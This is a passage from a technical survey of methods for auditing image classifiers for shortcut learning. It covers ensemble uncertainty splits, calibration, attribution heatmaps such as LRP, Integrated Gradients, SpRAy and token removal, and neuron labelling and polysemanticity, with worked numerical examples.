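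A more practical problem is that small ensembles of confident networks cannot show much disagreement. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) proves this for two classes and supports it with simulations for more. In the fourth row of the table, one network is certain and the other is 90% sure. Disagreement makes up less than a fifth of their total uncertainty, and that share is the largest possible for two networks choosing between two labels at that total. The limit applies when average entropy is below 1/*M* bits for *M* networks, or 0.2 bits for five, so adding networks weakens it.

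Christensen and colleagues also trained ensembles of different sizes on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits. As the networks grew from 4 to 41 million parameters, the share of uncertainty due to disagreement fell to about 20%. Average entropy often identified images from classes left out of training better than disagreement did, even though disagreement is supposed to measure missing knowledge. The two parts also tend to rise and fall together. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark in which their rank correlation on CIFAR-10 was at least 0.88 for the methods compared. It also cites a further comparison in which ensembles with the entropy split separated the two parts best, but still not fully.

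Other replies keep the formula but drop the idea that each part has one fixed meaning. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues that the split depends on what the owner will deploy. If the owner will pick one network from the ensemble, disagreement measures the risk of picking the wrong one. If the owner will deploy the average of all the networks, that average is a single model, and the same disagreement becomes part of its ordinary entropy. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and proposes starting from the decision to be made and the consequences of getting it wrong.

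Given these objections, the split seems useful in an audit for sorting images, but not for drawing final conclusions about them. Strong disagreement on an image is good evidence that the networks learned different rules, but weak disagreement tells us little when the networks are large and confident.

### Models with equal scores and different rules

When training data is underspecified, networks trained on it can have equal test scores but behave differently on other data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) made this problem widely known. The robot policies that followed the camera angle in some training runs and ignored it in others are probably an example.

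More data of the same kind may not help. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small example. All the training data comes from one region, where labels are coin flips. In a second region, the label is fixed by a hidden bit that the first region's data doesn't depend on. The formula classifies all of the uncertainty about the second region, which is 1 bit, as epistemic. No amount of data from the first region reduces this uncertainty, but a single label from the second region removes it. This contradicts the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove.

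Young accepts that the definition can be defended in principle if "more data" includes data from elsewhere, but answers that people apply it to data from the same source, for example when they collect more samples wherever an ensemble disagrees. An audit faces the same problem whenever a cue always matches the label. If every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand, more such pictures will not show whether the label means the animal or the background, but one labelled picture of a cow in the desert would.

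The cow and camel example comes from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), which trains one network with two or more output layers, called heads. Every head must label the training images correctly. To make the heads give different answers on other images, training also pushes their predictions towards statistical independence on unlabelled images from the setting where the model will be used, including some cows on sand and camels on grass. A person then labels a few of the images on which the heads differ most, and keeps the head that gets the most right.

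Training the heads to be independent works better here than training them to disagree. Suppose the four combinations of animal and background are equally common among the unlabelled images. A head that uses the animal and a head that uses the background will agree half the time, and knowing one answer gives no information about the other. A head that always contradicted the animal head would disagree on every image but still use the animal. Its answers could be predicted perfectly from the other head's, so the training penalty would be as high as for two identical heads.

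Lee and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds with the minority groups removed from training, so the background always matched the bird. Their method reached 82.4% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two. They also used the images that pair a digit with a photograph of a car or truck, where the photograph was the intended cue. Existing methods did no better than guessing on new combinations, while theirs exceeded 75% accuracy. Heatmaps showed that one head used the digit and the other used the photograph, so a person could have chosen the right head from a single training image.

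The method needs unlabelled images in which the cues separate. Without them, an auditor may still be able to separate the cues in the network's internal activations. The method is also not the best choice for every dataset. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits with its minority groups left in, Lee and colleagues' method reached 55.0% accuracy in the worst group, while a method that gives more weight to misclassified training images reached 81.1%. Both methods were tuned using group labels. When they were tuned using only average accuracy, Lee and colleagues' method did better, with 55.0% against 40.6% for the other method.

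### Calibrating the model and letting it abstain

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The simplest correction divides all the logits by a constant called the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the logits of 4 and 1 that gave "horse" 95% become 2 and 0.5, and its probability falls to 82%. The winning label stays the same, so this cannot remove a shortcut. A single temperature also changes both parts of an ensemble's uncertainty, average entropy and disagreement, together. *JUCAL* (2026) uses two parameters, one mainly for each part, though each parameter still affects the other part somewhat.

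Calibrated confidence lets the owner set a threshold below which the model abstains and passes the image to a person. The share of images it still answers is its coverage. Suppose a model is right on 99% of 900 clear images and on half of 100 ambiguous ones. Its accuracy is 94.1% if it answers everything. Abstaining on the ambiguous images raises its accuracy to 99% and lowers its coverage to 90%. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a 2017 ImageNet result in which a network answered 60% of the images, and the correct label was missing from its five best guesses on 2% of those. It also cites work from 2022 showing that a model's confidence can be badly calibrated on the images it answers.

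Comparing models by the area under the accuracy-coverage curve can also mislead. This area favours models that were already accurate at full coverage, as *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) notes, so it partly measures accuracy rather than how well a model chooses when to abstain. An auditor can avoid some of this problem by comparing error rates at a fixed level of coverage that the owner can accept.

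When the model abstains on an image, the two parts of the entropy split suggest different responses. If average entropy is high, the system can return several labels, or someone can take a better picture. If disagreement is high, a person should label the image, and the auditor should look for more images like it.

None of this protects against a shortcut. If the model that uses only the colour of tissue slides gives every answer with 98% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated on the original 1,000 slides, where it is right 98% of the time. At a hospital where the stain is unrelated to the diagnosis, it would be right half the time and still 98% confident. A 95% confidence threshold would accept every answer in both places.

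### When every network learns the same shortcut

One experiment suggests that an ensemble can sometimes catch this. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, grouped the handwritten digits 1 to 9 into three classes and gave each class its own colour in training. They trained ensembles of three small networks, then tested them on uncoloured zeros, which were absent from training. When colour had always matched the class, each network was almost certain of its answer, but the networks disagreed with each other almost as much as possible. When the training images had no colour, the uncertainty was spread over a wide range. Wimmer and colleagues suggest that this helps to reconcile the two views of epistemic uncertainty, because shortcuts produce confident disagreement while ordinary ignorance produces a broader spread.

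But the zeros had no colour. The networks had learned to use colour, so their predictions differed without it. A shortcut does most harm when the cue is present and points to the wrong class, and networks that share the shortcut should then agree. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen. In one of their tests, the cue was a single coloured pixel that always matched the class. The networks disagreed early in training and then began to agree again, although their accuracy on ordinary digits without the pixel was only 68%, compared with 97% for networks trained without a shortcut.

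Members of an ordinary ensemble tend to learn the same shortcuts because they are all biased toward simple cues. Lee and colleagues tested whether selecting the better member would help. They used labelled images to make the selection, as in their own method, from an ordinary ensemble trained on a version of Waterbirds in which every background matched the bird type. Worst-group accuracy rose only from 34.8% to 36.0% because neither member had learned to rely on the bird.

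This also undermines the common practice of asking people to label the images a model is least certain about. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) demonstrates the problem using a linear classifier. One feature determines the label, but another is spuriously correlated with it and tilts the classifier's boundary. Many points then lie far from the boundary on the wrong side, so the classifier confidently mislabels them and a search for uncertain points never selects them.

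The same would happen with the slides. Five networks that had all learned to rely on colour would each give a healthy purple slide a 98% probability of cancer. The total uncertainty would be 0.14 bits, with no disagreement between the networks, the same as for a purple slide that does show cancer. To tell the two slides apart, an auditor has to find out which part of the image produced the answer.

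## Heatmaps of one image and of a whole dataset

An attribution method divides a model's score for one image among the parts of that image, and a heatmap displays the shares. Methods define these shares differently. Some measure how the score responds to a tiny change in a pixel, some remove a region and record how much the score drops, and others pass the score backwards through the network layer by layer. Two heatmaps of the same decision can therefore look quite different without either being wrong.

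### Dividing a score between a mane and a tag

A network with two inputs is enough to show the differences. Let *x*₁ be the strength of a mane in the picture and *x*₂ the strength of a copyright tag. Two hidden units feed the logit *z* for "horse":

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + 3*x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*z* = 2*h*₁ + *h*₂

When both inputs are 1, *h*₁ is 4, *h*₂ is 1 and the logit is 9.

The simplest method uses the gradient, the rate at which the logit changes as one input changes. The gradient is 2·1 + 1·2 = 4 for the mane and 2·3 − 1 = 5 for the tag. It measures sensitivity, so it can be large for a tag that isn't in the picture. Multiplying the gradient by the input removes that problem. Here the values stay at 4 and 5 because both inputs are 1.

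Occlusion replaces an input with a neutral value and records how far the logit falls. Removing the tag lowers the logit from 9 to 4. Removing the mane instead lowers it from 9 to 6, a drop of only 3, because *h*₂ reaches zero and cannot go lower. The two drops add up to 8, which is less than the original logit of 9.

Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image *b*, often a black one, and averages the gradient along the straight path from the baseline to the real image:

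*IG*_i = (*x*_i − *b*_i) · ∫₀¹ [∂*z*/∂*x*_i at *b* + *t*(*x* − *b*)] d*t*

The shares always add up to the difference between the image's logit and the baseline's. If the baseline is black, however, *x*_i − *b*_i is zero for every black pixel, so a black border gets no credit even if the model relies on it.

The averaging matters most when two cues are each sufficient. Suppose the logit is the smaller of 1 and *x*₁ + *x*₂, and both inputs are again 1. Removing either the mane or the tag leaves the logit at 1. Occlusion and the gradient both give each cue a share of zero, although removing both cues would lower the logit to 0. Integrated Gradients gives each cue 0.5, because the logit rises only along the first half of the path.

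Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) starts at the output and hands the logit down to the layer below, in proportion to what each unit contributed. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, give one version of the rule. The relevance that unit *j* receives from unit *k* in the layer above is:

*R*_(j←k) = *a*_j(*w*_jk + *γw*⁺_jk) / Σ_i *a*_i(*w*_ik + *γw*⁺_ik) · *R*_k

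Here *a*_j is the activation of unit *j*, *w*_jk is the weight from *j* to *k*, and *w*⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. The sum runs over all the inputs to unit *k*. Each unit passes on all the relevance it receives, so the total stays the same from layer to layer, which is called the conservation property.

With *γ* = 0 in the small network, *h*₁ contributes 2·4 = 8 to the logit of 9, and *h*₂ contributes 1. The input to *h*₁ is 1 from the mane and 3 from the tag, so it passes 2 of its 8 to the mane and 6 to the tag. The input to *h*₂ is 2 from the mane and −1 from the tag, so it passes 2 to the mane and −1 to the tag. In total, the mane receives 4 and the tag 5. Setting *γ* to 1 doubles the positive weights, and *h*₂ then passes 1.33 to the mane and −0.33 to the tag.

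| Method | Mane | Tag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| LRP, *γ* = 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| LRP, *γ* = 1 | 3.33 | 5.67 | 9 |

A larger *γ* weakens negative contributions, which usually makes the heatmap cleaner, but the result then depends on the value a person picks. Conservation can't show which value is right, because many different divisions add up to 9. Three rows agree here because the network is simple and has no bias terms. In a deep network they usually differ, and separate tests are needed to check whether any of them matches the network's computation.

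Grad-CAM works on the feature maps near the end of a convolutional network instead of on pixels. It averages the gradient of the logit over all the positions in map *A*ᵏ to get a weight *α*_k, then adds up the weighted maps and discards negative totals:

Heatmap = max(0, Σ_k *α*_k *A*ᵏ)

It needs only one forward and one backward pass. But ResNet-50's last maps have 7 by 7 cells for a standard image, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels, and a thin copyright line falls in the same cell as the grass above it. Vision transformers have no such maps, so the version in *Token Transformation Matters* (2024) uses the last layer's attention weights for the summary token, the extra token from which the model computes its answer, and combines the parallel sets of weights using gradients.

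### Removing tokens from a vision transformer

A convolutional network needs a value at every pixel, so an occlusion test has to replace the hidden region with other pixel values, and the network may respond to those values. This is called missingness bias. In one set of partly masked photographs, ResNet-50 classified a panda as a soccer ball, a corgi as a doormat and a hen as a spotlight. A vision transformer accepts a list of tokens of any length, so a tester can leave out the tokens for the hidden region instead of replacing its pixels.

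*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) builds an audit on this. The models it studies cut each image into 196 patches, or tokens. The audit records the model's probability for the correct class, then runs the model again with each token removed in turn. A token's influence is the probability with all tokens minus the probability without that one. An earlier version of the study, *Detecting Regional Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers via Token Discarding* (2025), used the absolute size of the change, which also gives positive scores to patches that lowered the probability of the correct class.

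Each ImageNet validation image comes with a box that someone drew around the object. Kang and colleagues compare influence outside and inside the box using two ratios:

Average index = average influence outside / average influence inside

Maximum index = largest influence outside / largest influence inside

A value above 1 means the patches outside the box mattered more. Suppose the 40 tokens inside a box have an average influence of 0.01 and a maximum of 0.05. The 156 tokens outside have an average of 0.002, but one of them, on a watermark, has an influence of 0.10. The average index is then 0.2, which looks safe, but the maximum index is 2. The maximum index is therefore better at detecting small, strong cues, and it detected watermarks in the ImageNet study.

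The study compared three transformers of the same design. One learned from labels alone. The other two first learned from unlabelled images, DINO by training one network to match another's output and MAE by filling in missing patches. Kang and colleagues set aside 11,221 images whose box covered almost everything. Of the rest, all three models classified 26,317 correctly, and at least one model got the other 12,458 wrong. The average results were:

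| Model | Average index, all correct | Maximum index, all correct | Maximum index, at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| DINO | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| MAE | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

DINO depended least on what was outside the box, although it has the same architecture as the others. The maximum index varied much more between images than between models, with a standard deviation of 0.64 to 0.76 on the correctly classified images.

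The maximum index is higher for small objects. For the model trained on labels only, it averaged 0.88 when the box covered at most 40 tokens and 0.51 when it covered more than 120 (again on correctly classified images). Box size alone may explain some of this difference, because if influence were scattered over the image at random, the largest of the 196 values would fall outside a 20-token box about 90% of the time. An auditor should compare images with boxes of similar size before concluding that a model relies more on the background for one class than for another.

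Space bar, puck and ping-pong ball had the highest indices for all three models on correctly classified images, with maximums between 2.6 and 5.0. A ping-pong ball may fill a single token, and the model gets much of its evidence from the players. For the space bar, most of the evidence comes from the rest of the keyboard, and ImageNet has another class for typewriter keyboards with nearly identical pictures. It is hard to call the keyboard a shortcut, because a space bar is difficult to recognise without one. The boxes are also inconsistent. One picture of rapeseed has a box around a few plants, and another has a box around the whole field. A high index therefore shows that the model used something outside the box, but a person still has to judge whether that was appropriate.

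Kang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the indices against known spurious correlations. They did compare the indices with a second test, which adds noise inside or outside a region marked by people and measures which does more damage. On 4,375 images, the two tests agreed about whether the area outside the region mattered more in 60% to 80% of cases, depending on the model and the index. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because two unrelated tests that each flagged 30% of the images would agree on 58% of them by chance.

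The method requires 197 runs of the model per image. Attention maps require only one, but the average index computed from them correlated well with the original index only for DINO (0.81 on correctly classified images, compared with 0.23 for the model trained only on labels). With Grad-CAM, the correlation was below 0.1 for all three models.

Removing one token at a time can miss redundant evidence, such as the mane and the tag that were each sufficient on their own. If a watermark covers eight tokens and any two are enough to recognise it, removing one changes nothing, so all eight have an influence near zero. Kang and colleagues note that their measure leaves out such interactions between tokens.

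### Masking groups of patches in CLIP

Removing similar patches together deals with part of this problem. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) does so for CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its vector with the vector of each class name. The method clusters the patch vectors, so that sky, grass and bird, for example, form separate regions. It then masks one cluster at a time by setting the attention scores for its patches to minus infinity in every layer, which gives them a weight of zero after softmax. The importance of a cluster is the resulting fall in similarity between image and text, divided by the sum of the falls for all clusters. If masking the bird lowers the similarity by 0.09 and masking the grass lowers it by 0.03, and these are the only clusters, the bird has an importance of 75% and the grass 25%.

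*Concept Regions Matter* uses these heatmaps to sort CLIP's errors. For each wrong answer, it computes the heatmap of the class that CLIP chose, then checks whether the heatmap overlaps more with the object or with the background. By this measure, background errors made up 9.1% of errors on ImageNet and 6.7% on Counter Animals, a benchmark of animal photographs whose easy and hard sets differ in background. Confusion between similar classes, such as two kinds of ape, was more common, at 46.6% and 60.4%. The share of background errors was about the same in the easy and hard sets, so *Concept Regions Matter* questions whether the backgrounds cause CLIP's lower accuracy on the hard set.

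That conclusion probably goes too far, because the heatmap explains one class's score and not the choice between two classes. Suppose a photograph shows a grass snake beside a pond. The snake adds 0.20 to the similarity with "grass snake" and 0.19 to the similarity with "water snake", while the pond adds 0.01 and 0.04 respectively. CLIP answers "water snake", with 0.23 against 0.21. The heatmap for "water snake" attributes 83% of the score to the animal, so the error counts as both an object error and a confusion between similar classes. But the animal added slightly more to the score of the correct class, and the pond changed the answer. Subtracting the correct class's heatmap from the chosen class's would show this, provided both use the raw drops in similarity, since normalised shares cannot be subtracted meaningfully.

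Results on the method's accompanying dataset fit this reading. *Concept Regions Matter* took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 new backgrounds. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 percentage points on average, and by more than 50 in some classes, but background errors rose to only 15.6% of all errors. Either the editing damaged the objects, or the backgrounds changed many answers without receiving most of the heat in the heatmaps, or both.

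Shrinking the object raised the share of background errors most, to 50.7% for one small version of CLIP. Changing the viewpoint also lowered accuracy steeply, but in most of the models compared it did not raise that share much. This suggests that unfamiliar viewpoints cause a different kind of failure. The result for small objects is harder to interpret, because a coarse cluster that includes a tiny object also includes a lot of the background around it.

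### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Someone who looks at one heatmap at a time can miss a cue that appears in 5% of a class, or see it once and dismiss it. Clustering the images themselves is not much better, because it finds every regularity in the collection, including those that the model ignores. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, clusters the heatmaps instead:

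1. Choose a class, and compute a heatmap for that class on each of its images, usually with LRP.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size and put them on a common scale.
3. Build a similarity graph. Each heatmap is a node, with links to the heatmaps most similar to it. The matrix *W* holds the strengths of the links.
4. Compute the graph Laplacian, *L* = *D* − *W*, where *D* is a diagonal matrix of each node's total link strength.
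5. Find the smallest eigenvalues of *L* and their eigenvectors. The number of eigenvalues near zero, before the first large jump, suggests the number of clusters.
6. Describe each heatmap by its entries in those eigenvectors and cluster these short descriptions.
7. Have a person look at the images and heatmaps in each cluster and decide what they share.

An example with five heatmaps shows why the number of eigenvalues at or near zero matches the number of clusters. Three heatmaps concentrate on the horse and two on the tag, and every pair within a set is linked with strength 1. With no links between the sets, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, with one zero for each set. Adding a weak link of 0.1 between one horse heatmap and one tag heatmap raises the second eigenvalue to only about 0.08, still far below the next one at about 2. The eigenvector of the second eigenvalue is positive for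 one set and negative for the other, so it separates them even though the graph is now connected.

In the PASCAL VOC horse pictures, SpRAy found four patterns for the older classifier that relied on copyright tags. One was the horse and its rider, another was hurdles and other surroundings of riding, and the last two were the tag in upright pictures and the tag in wide ones. The tag produced two clusters because SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, and the tag's position varies with the picture's shape. A cue that always appears in the same place, such as the padding around the aeroplanes, forms a tight cluster, but SpRAy may well miss a fire hydrant that could be anywhere in the frame, because the resulting heatmaps have little in common.

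The last step limits how far the method scales. Ten images from each of eight clusters come to 80 per class, or 80,000 for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Anders and colleagues therefore extended SpRAy to automate more of the search in large collections. They reported Clever Hans behaviour in models trained on ImageNet, as well as biases and artefacts in Adience, a set of face photographs, and in the ISIC 2019 collection of skin lesions. They also explain that such cues are hard to spot because they supply only part of the evidence. A copyright tag nearly always appears alongside a real horse, and the rest of the heat falls on the horse. Deciding whether a cluster shows a fault or a legitimate feature often takes expert knowledge. Dermatologists, for instance, would have to say whether the skin around a lesion matters to the diagnosis.

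An auditor can also separate the patterns inside a single heatmap. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) does this at one of the network's middle layers. The relevance at a position in that layer is Σ_k *a*_k *c*_k, where *a*_k is the activation of unit *k* and *c*_k is the relevance it receives per unit of activation. DRSA divides the space of activations into perpendicular subspaces, described by matrices *U*₁, *U*₂ and so on, which together cover the whole space. The relevance then splits exactly:

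Σ_k *a*_k *c*_k = Σ_s (*U*_sᵀ*a*) · (*U*_sᵀ*c*)

The method chooses the subspaces so that each carries a lot of relevance, preferably in different images or regions. Propagating each term down to the pixels separately gives several heatmaps that add up to the original one. One might show the horse and another the tag. Unlike SpRAy, the method can separate two cues at the same spot if the network represents them along different directions. A person still has to work out what each heatmap means.

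### Comparing heatmaps for a known attribute

SpRAy produces clusters without indicating which of them have anything to do with a shortcut. An auditor who already suspects a particular cue, and has labels for it, can ask a narrower question. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, compare the heatmaps of three models on each image:

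- the model under audit
- a reference model for the same task, trained on data in which the cue and the label are roughly independent
- an attribute model, trained on that balanced data to predict the cue itself, such as the patient's sex or the hospital

They lay a grid over each heatmap, average the relevance in each cell, and rank the cells from least to most relevant. This gives three lists of ranks for every image: *u* for the audited model, *v* for the attribute model and *w* for the reference model. A plain correlation between *u* and *v* would be misleading, because all three models may give high ranks to the middle of the picture. The method therefore uses linear regression to remove from *u* and *v* whatever *w* predicts, and correlates the remainders. The result is a partial correlation, which also follows from the three ordinary correlations:

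*r*_uv·w = (*r*_uv − *r*_uw *r*_vw) / √((1 − *r*_uw²)(1 − *r*_vw²))

If the audited model's ranks correlate at 0.5 with the attribute model's and at 0.6 with the reference model's, and the attribute and reference models' ranks correlate at 0.3, the shortcut alignment is 0.42. Swapping *v* and *w* gives a task alignment of 0.54.

Apart from a constant, a correlation is a sum of products, one per cell, so the method can also show which cells produced it. Achara and colleagues keep the positive products and get two maps for each image, one for the shortcut and one for the task. They join each image's two maps into one vector and group the vectors with either K-means, which puts each image in one group, or non-negative matrix factorisation, which lets an image belong partly to several. They call the results shortcut groups.

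Achara and colleagues tested this on five datasets after planting a strong correlation in each. In the chest X-rays, 90% of the training images with fluid around the lungs came from women, and 90% of those without it came from men. On a balanced test set, the audited ResNet-50's accuracy differed by 41 percentage points between its best and worst groups, compared with 12 for the reference model. The shortcut maps mostly highlighted areas around the breast shadow and below the lungs, while the task maps mostly highlighted the lungs. A network could plausibly use the areas in the shortcut maps to recognise a patient's sex, and then rely on sex instead of signs of the disease.

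The celebrity portraits gave the clearest example of a group that a reviewer could act on. The task was to recognise blond hair, and few blond people in the training data were men. Among the ten portraits most typical of one shortcut group, nine showed men, eight showed blond people, and the transformer misclassified nine. Achara and colleagues also estimated each group's error rate from half of the test images and used it to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% of images contained well over the 20% of errors expected from a random selection, though the ranking requires correctly labelled test images.

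To test whether the maps mark regions that affect the answer, they covered an eighth of each image. On Waterbirds, covering the task regions lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.5 points, while covering random regions lowered it by 8.7. Covering the shortcut regions raised accuracy by 1.3 points but did not narrow the gap between the best and worst groups. The maps thus located the birds convincingly, but the result for the background is weaker, perhaps because covering an eighth of an image leaves much of the background visible. The shortcut maps did better on the X-rays, where covering the shortcut regions narrowed the transformer's gap by 7.3 points and covering random regions widened it by 23.2.

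They also weakened the activations at shortcut locations and strengthened those at task locations, without retraining. This narrowed the transformer's gap by 12.8 points on the X-rays and 9.7 on Waterbirds. After five rounds, with the maps recomputed before each repeat, the gap had narrowed by 20.3 and 17.7 points in total.

A cell in these maps counts as positive support when both models rank it higher than expected or both rank it lower, so a bright cell isn't necessarily one the model used. The grid also relies on the same cell meaning the same thing in different images. This is roughly true of portraits and chest X-rays, but not of tissue samples or bird photos, where the bird can be anywhere in the picture.

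A larger obstacle is that the method needs labels for the suspected cue and enough balanced data to train two more models. An owner with that much data could often deploy the reference model instead. On Waterbirds, the reference transformer had a gap of 6 points, compared with 42 for the audited one. The reference model's gap is not always small, though, and the reference ResNet-50 still had a gap of 28 points on tissue samples from several hospitals. The analysis makes more sense for a model that is already in use, when the owner needs to know what went wrong and which past decisions to review.

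### Choosing a method

If the auditor can see only a closed model's scores, occlusion is the practical option, and repeating it with several fill colours shows whether the colour affects the result. With access to the network, LRP and Integrated Gradients give finer detail, while Grad-CAM is quick but too coarse for small text. For a vision transformer, token removal avoids the need for a fill colour. It suits a cue that occupies one or two patches, while masking whole clusters suits a larger region such as a lawn.

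For a dataset, SpRAy suits the start of an audit because it doesn't need a list of suspected shortcuts. It is particularly useful for finding tags, borders and other marks in fixed positions. The shortcut-group method suits a later stage, when the auditor has a specific attribute in mind and wants to know where in the image it influences the decision. Achara and colleagues suggest first searching for subsets with many errors to find candidate attributes, then testing the candidates one at a time.

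### Cues that have no place of their own

All of these methods show where the evidence is, so they help only if the shortcut and the object are in different places. The watermark in ImageNet's carton pictures often lies over the carton. A heatmap that highlights that area looks correct unless its resolution is fine enough to show the lettering. Measures that compare the inside of a bounding box with the outside would count the watermark as part of the carton. A chest tube in front of a lung causes the same problem.

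Reliance on colour is even harder to spot in heatmaps. A model might diagnose the tissue slides by adding up how purple each pixel is. Every purple pixel would get an equal share of the score and the clear glass would get nothing, so the heatmap would trace the outline of the tissue. A pathologist would probably find this reassuring, although the model cannot recognise cells. SpRAy would not help much, because the heatmaps would follow the shape of each sample, which differs from slide to slide.

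Token removal also fails when many tokens carry the same information. If the model uses the average colour of the tokens it receives, removing one purple token from a uniformly purple slide leaves the average unchanged. Every token then has an influence of about zero, and the indices become ratios of two very small numbers. Hospital cues in chest X-rays cause a similar problem, because the hospital can be identified from many different regions and hiding one leaves the others visible.

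Achara and colleagues found the same limit in real medical images. Differences in staining, scanner, colour calibration and texture can reveal which hospital a tissue sample came from or which collection a skin photograph came from. The shortcut maps for the tissue samples were mostly diffuse, and suppressing the shortcut locations did not reliably narrow the gap in either dataset.

An auditor who suspects that a model relies on colour can recolour a purple slide pink and compare the model's scores for the two versions. If the diagnosis changes although the cells are the same, the model relies on colour, whatever the heatmap looks like. If nobody suspects colour, heatmaps are unlikely to reveal this, and the auditor has to examine what the network's internal units respond to.

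## Neurons and concepts inside the network

If a model uses a watermark, a stain colour or a water background to make decisions, its activations must contain information about that cue. Examining the activations can reveal cues that heatmaps don't show, but finding a cue there shows only that the model represents it, not that its decisions depend on it. The auditor can study individual units or look for directions, which are patterns of activation across many units.

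### Labelling single units

To find out what a unit responds to, the auditor runs many images through the network, collects the patches that activate the unit most strongly, and looks for what they share. In a convolutional network, a unit usually means a channel, the map that one filter produces.

Network Dissection automated this in 2017. It needs images in which people have outlined objects, parts and materials, and it gives each unit the label whose outlines best match where the unit is active. If a unit is active on 100 pixels, a dog's outline covers 80, and the two share 60, the match is 60 / (100 + 80 − 60) = 0.5.

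Later methods do not need the outlines. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) labels units using CLIP, a model that links images and words, and *LINE* (2026) has a language model revise its labels over several rounds. Different methods often give the same unit different labels. For one unit in an early layer of ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect gave "snorkeling", Network Dissection gave "veined", and a third method gave "blue object". The last is probably closest, since early units mostly respond to colours and edges. An auditor looking for colour cues would miss this unit if its only label were "snorkeling".

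A high test score shows that a label fits a unit, but not that it is the only or the best label. For another ResNet-50 unit, three methods chose "chameleon", "lizard" and "viper". *LINE* scored each label by how well the unit's activation separates images that fit the label from other images, and all three had an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99.

Labels based on the strongest activations can also leave out what a unit responds to at moderate levels. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) instead describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, using images from several ranges of activation. One unit's description is 2.12 × lemur + 1.19 × beverage + 0.36 × mammal + 0.44. The predicted activation is 2.92 for a lemur, which is also a mammal, 1.63 for a drink, and 0.44 for an image with none of these. The top few images might all show lemurs, and a label based only on them would leave out drinks.

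### Units that respond to unrelated things

The lemur and beverage unit is polysemantic. One explanation for such units is superposition. A network may need to represent more concepts than it has units, and sharing a unit between two concepts does little harm if they rarely appear in the same picture.

*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of channel 1660 near the end of a ResNet-50, which responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. An auditor who had seen it respond only to cauliflowers would misread its activation on a picture of a clock, and switching the channel off would affect both classes.

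To test whether a channel that matters to two classes is polysemantic, the method measures how much each unit in the previous layer contributes to the channel, averaged over the images of each class. Two breeds of dog should activate the channel through much the same earlier units, but a clock and a cauliflower should not. The method calls the channel polysemantic if the cosine similarity between the two lists of contributions is below 0.5. Channel 1660, the showcase example, was only just below this threshold, at 0.47.

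Estimates of how common these units are depend on the method. *PURE* (2024) also uses earlier units to separate a unit's meanings. It found that splitting each unit in two made a few hundred of the 2,048 units near the end of ResNet-50 clearly more coherent. Two parts are not always enough, since one of those units seemed to have three meanings. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) leaves the unit whole and gives it several labels, using CLIP to remove near-duplicates.

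### The polysemanticity index

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, propose a score for ranking units. They take the 50 patches that activate a unit most, turn each into a vector with CLIP, and group the vectors into two to five clusters. They then measure:

- *S*, how compact and well separated the clusters are
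- *Q*, how closely the clusters match the class labels of the images
- *D*, how much better each cluster fits its best text description than its second best

To allow for chance, they compare each measurement *X* with its mean *μ* and standard deviation *s* on randomised data, convert the result to a number between 0 and 1, and multiply the three numbers:

*X̂* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*X* − *μ*)/*s*))

PSI = *Ŝ* · *Q̂* · *D̂*

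A measurement at chance level becomes 0.5, so a unit with no structure scores about 0.125. A unit two standard deviations above chance on all three measurements scores 0.68.

The index separated real units from randomised data with an AUC of 0.987 in the last stage of ResNet-50 and 0.940 in the stage before. This separation does not show that a unit is polysemantic, because the patches of a unit that responds only to dog faces also have structure, such as left and right profiles.

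The ranking is also unstable. Using 40 patches instead of 50 gave a rank correlation of only about 0.42 with the original ranking, and *D* scores from before and after a change of text encoder had a correlation of 0.21. Gupta and Kumar describe the randomisation for *S* as randomly rotating the vectors, but rotation preserves every distance, so the clusters should be as compact as before and *Ŝ* should stay near 0.5. Yet they report that *Ŝ* alone perfectly separates real units from randomised ones, so their code presumably does something other than rotate the vectors.

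They also tested ten high-scoring units by pasting patches into images. Replacing a unit's strongest patch with another from the same cluster raised the unit's activation slightly, while replacing it with one from the unit's other cluster lowered it. This confirms that the clusters differ, but the drop is odd for a unit that supposedly responds to both. For now, the index seems useful for choosing which units to look at first, but not for measuring how polysemantic a network is.

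### Splitting a unit without changing the model

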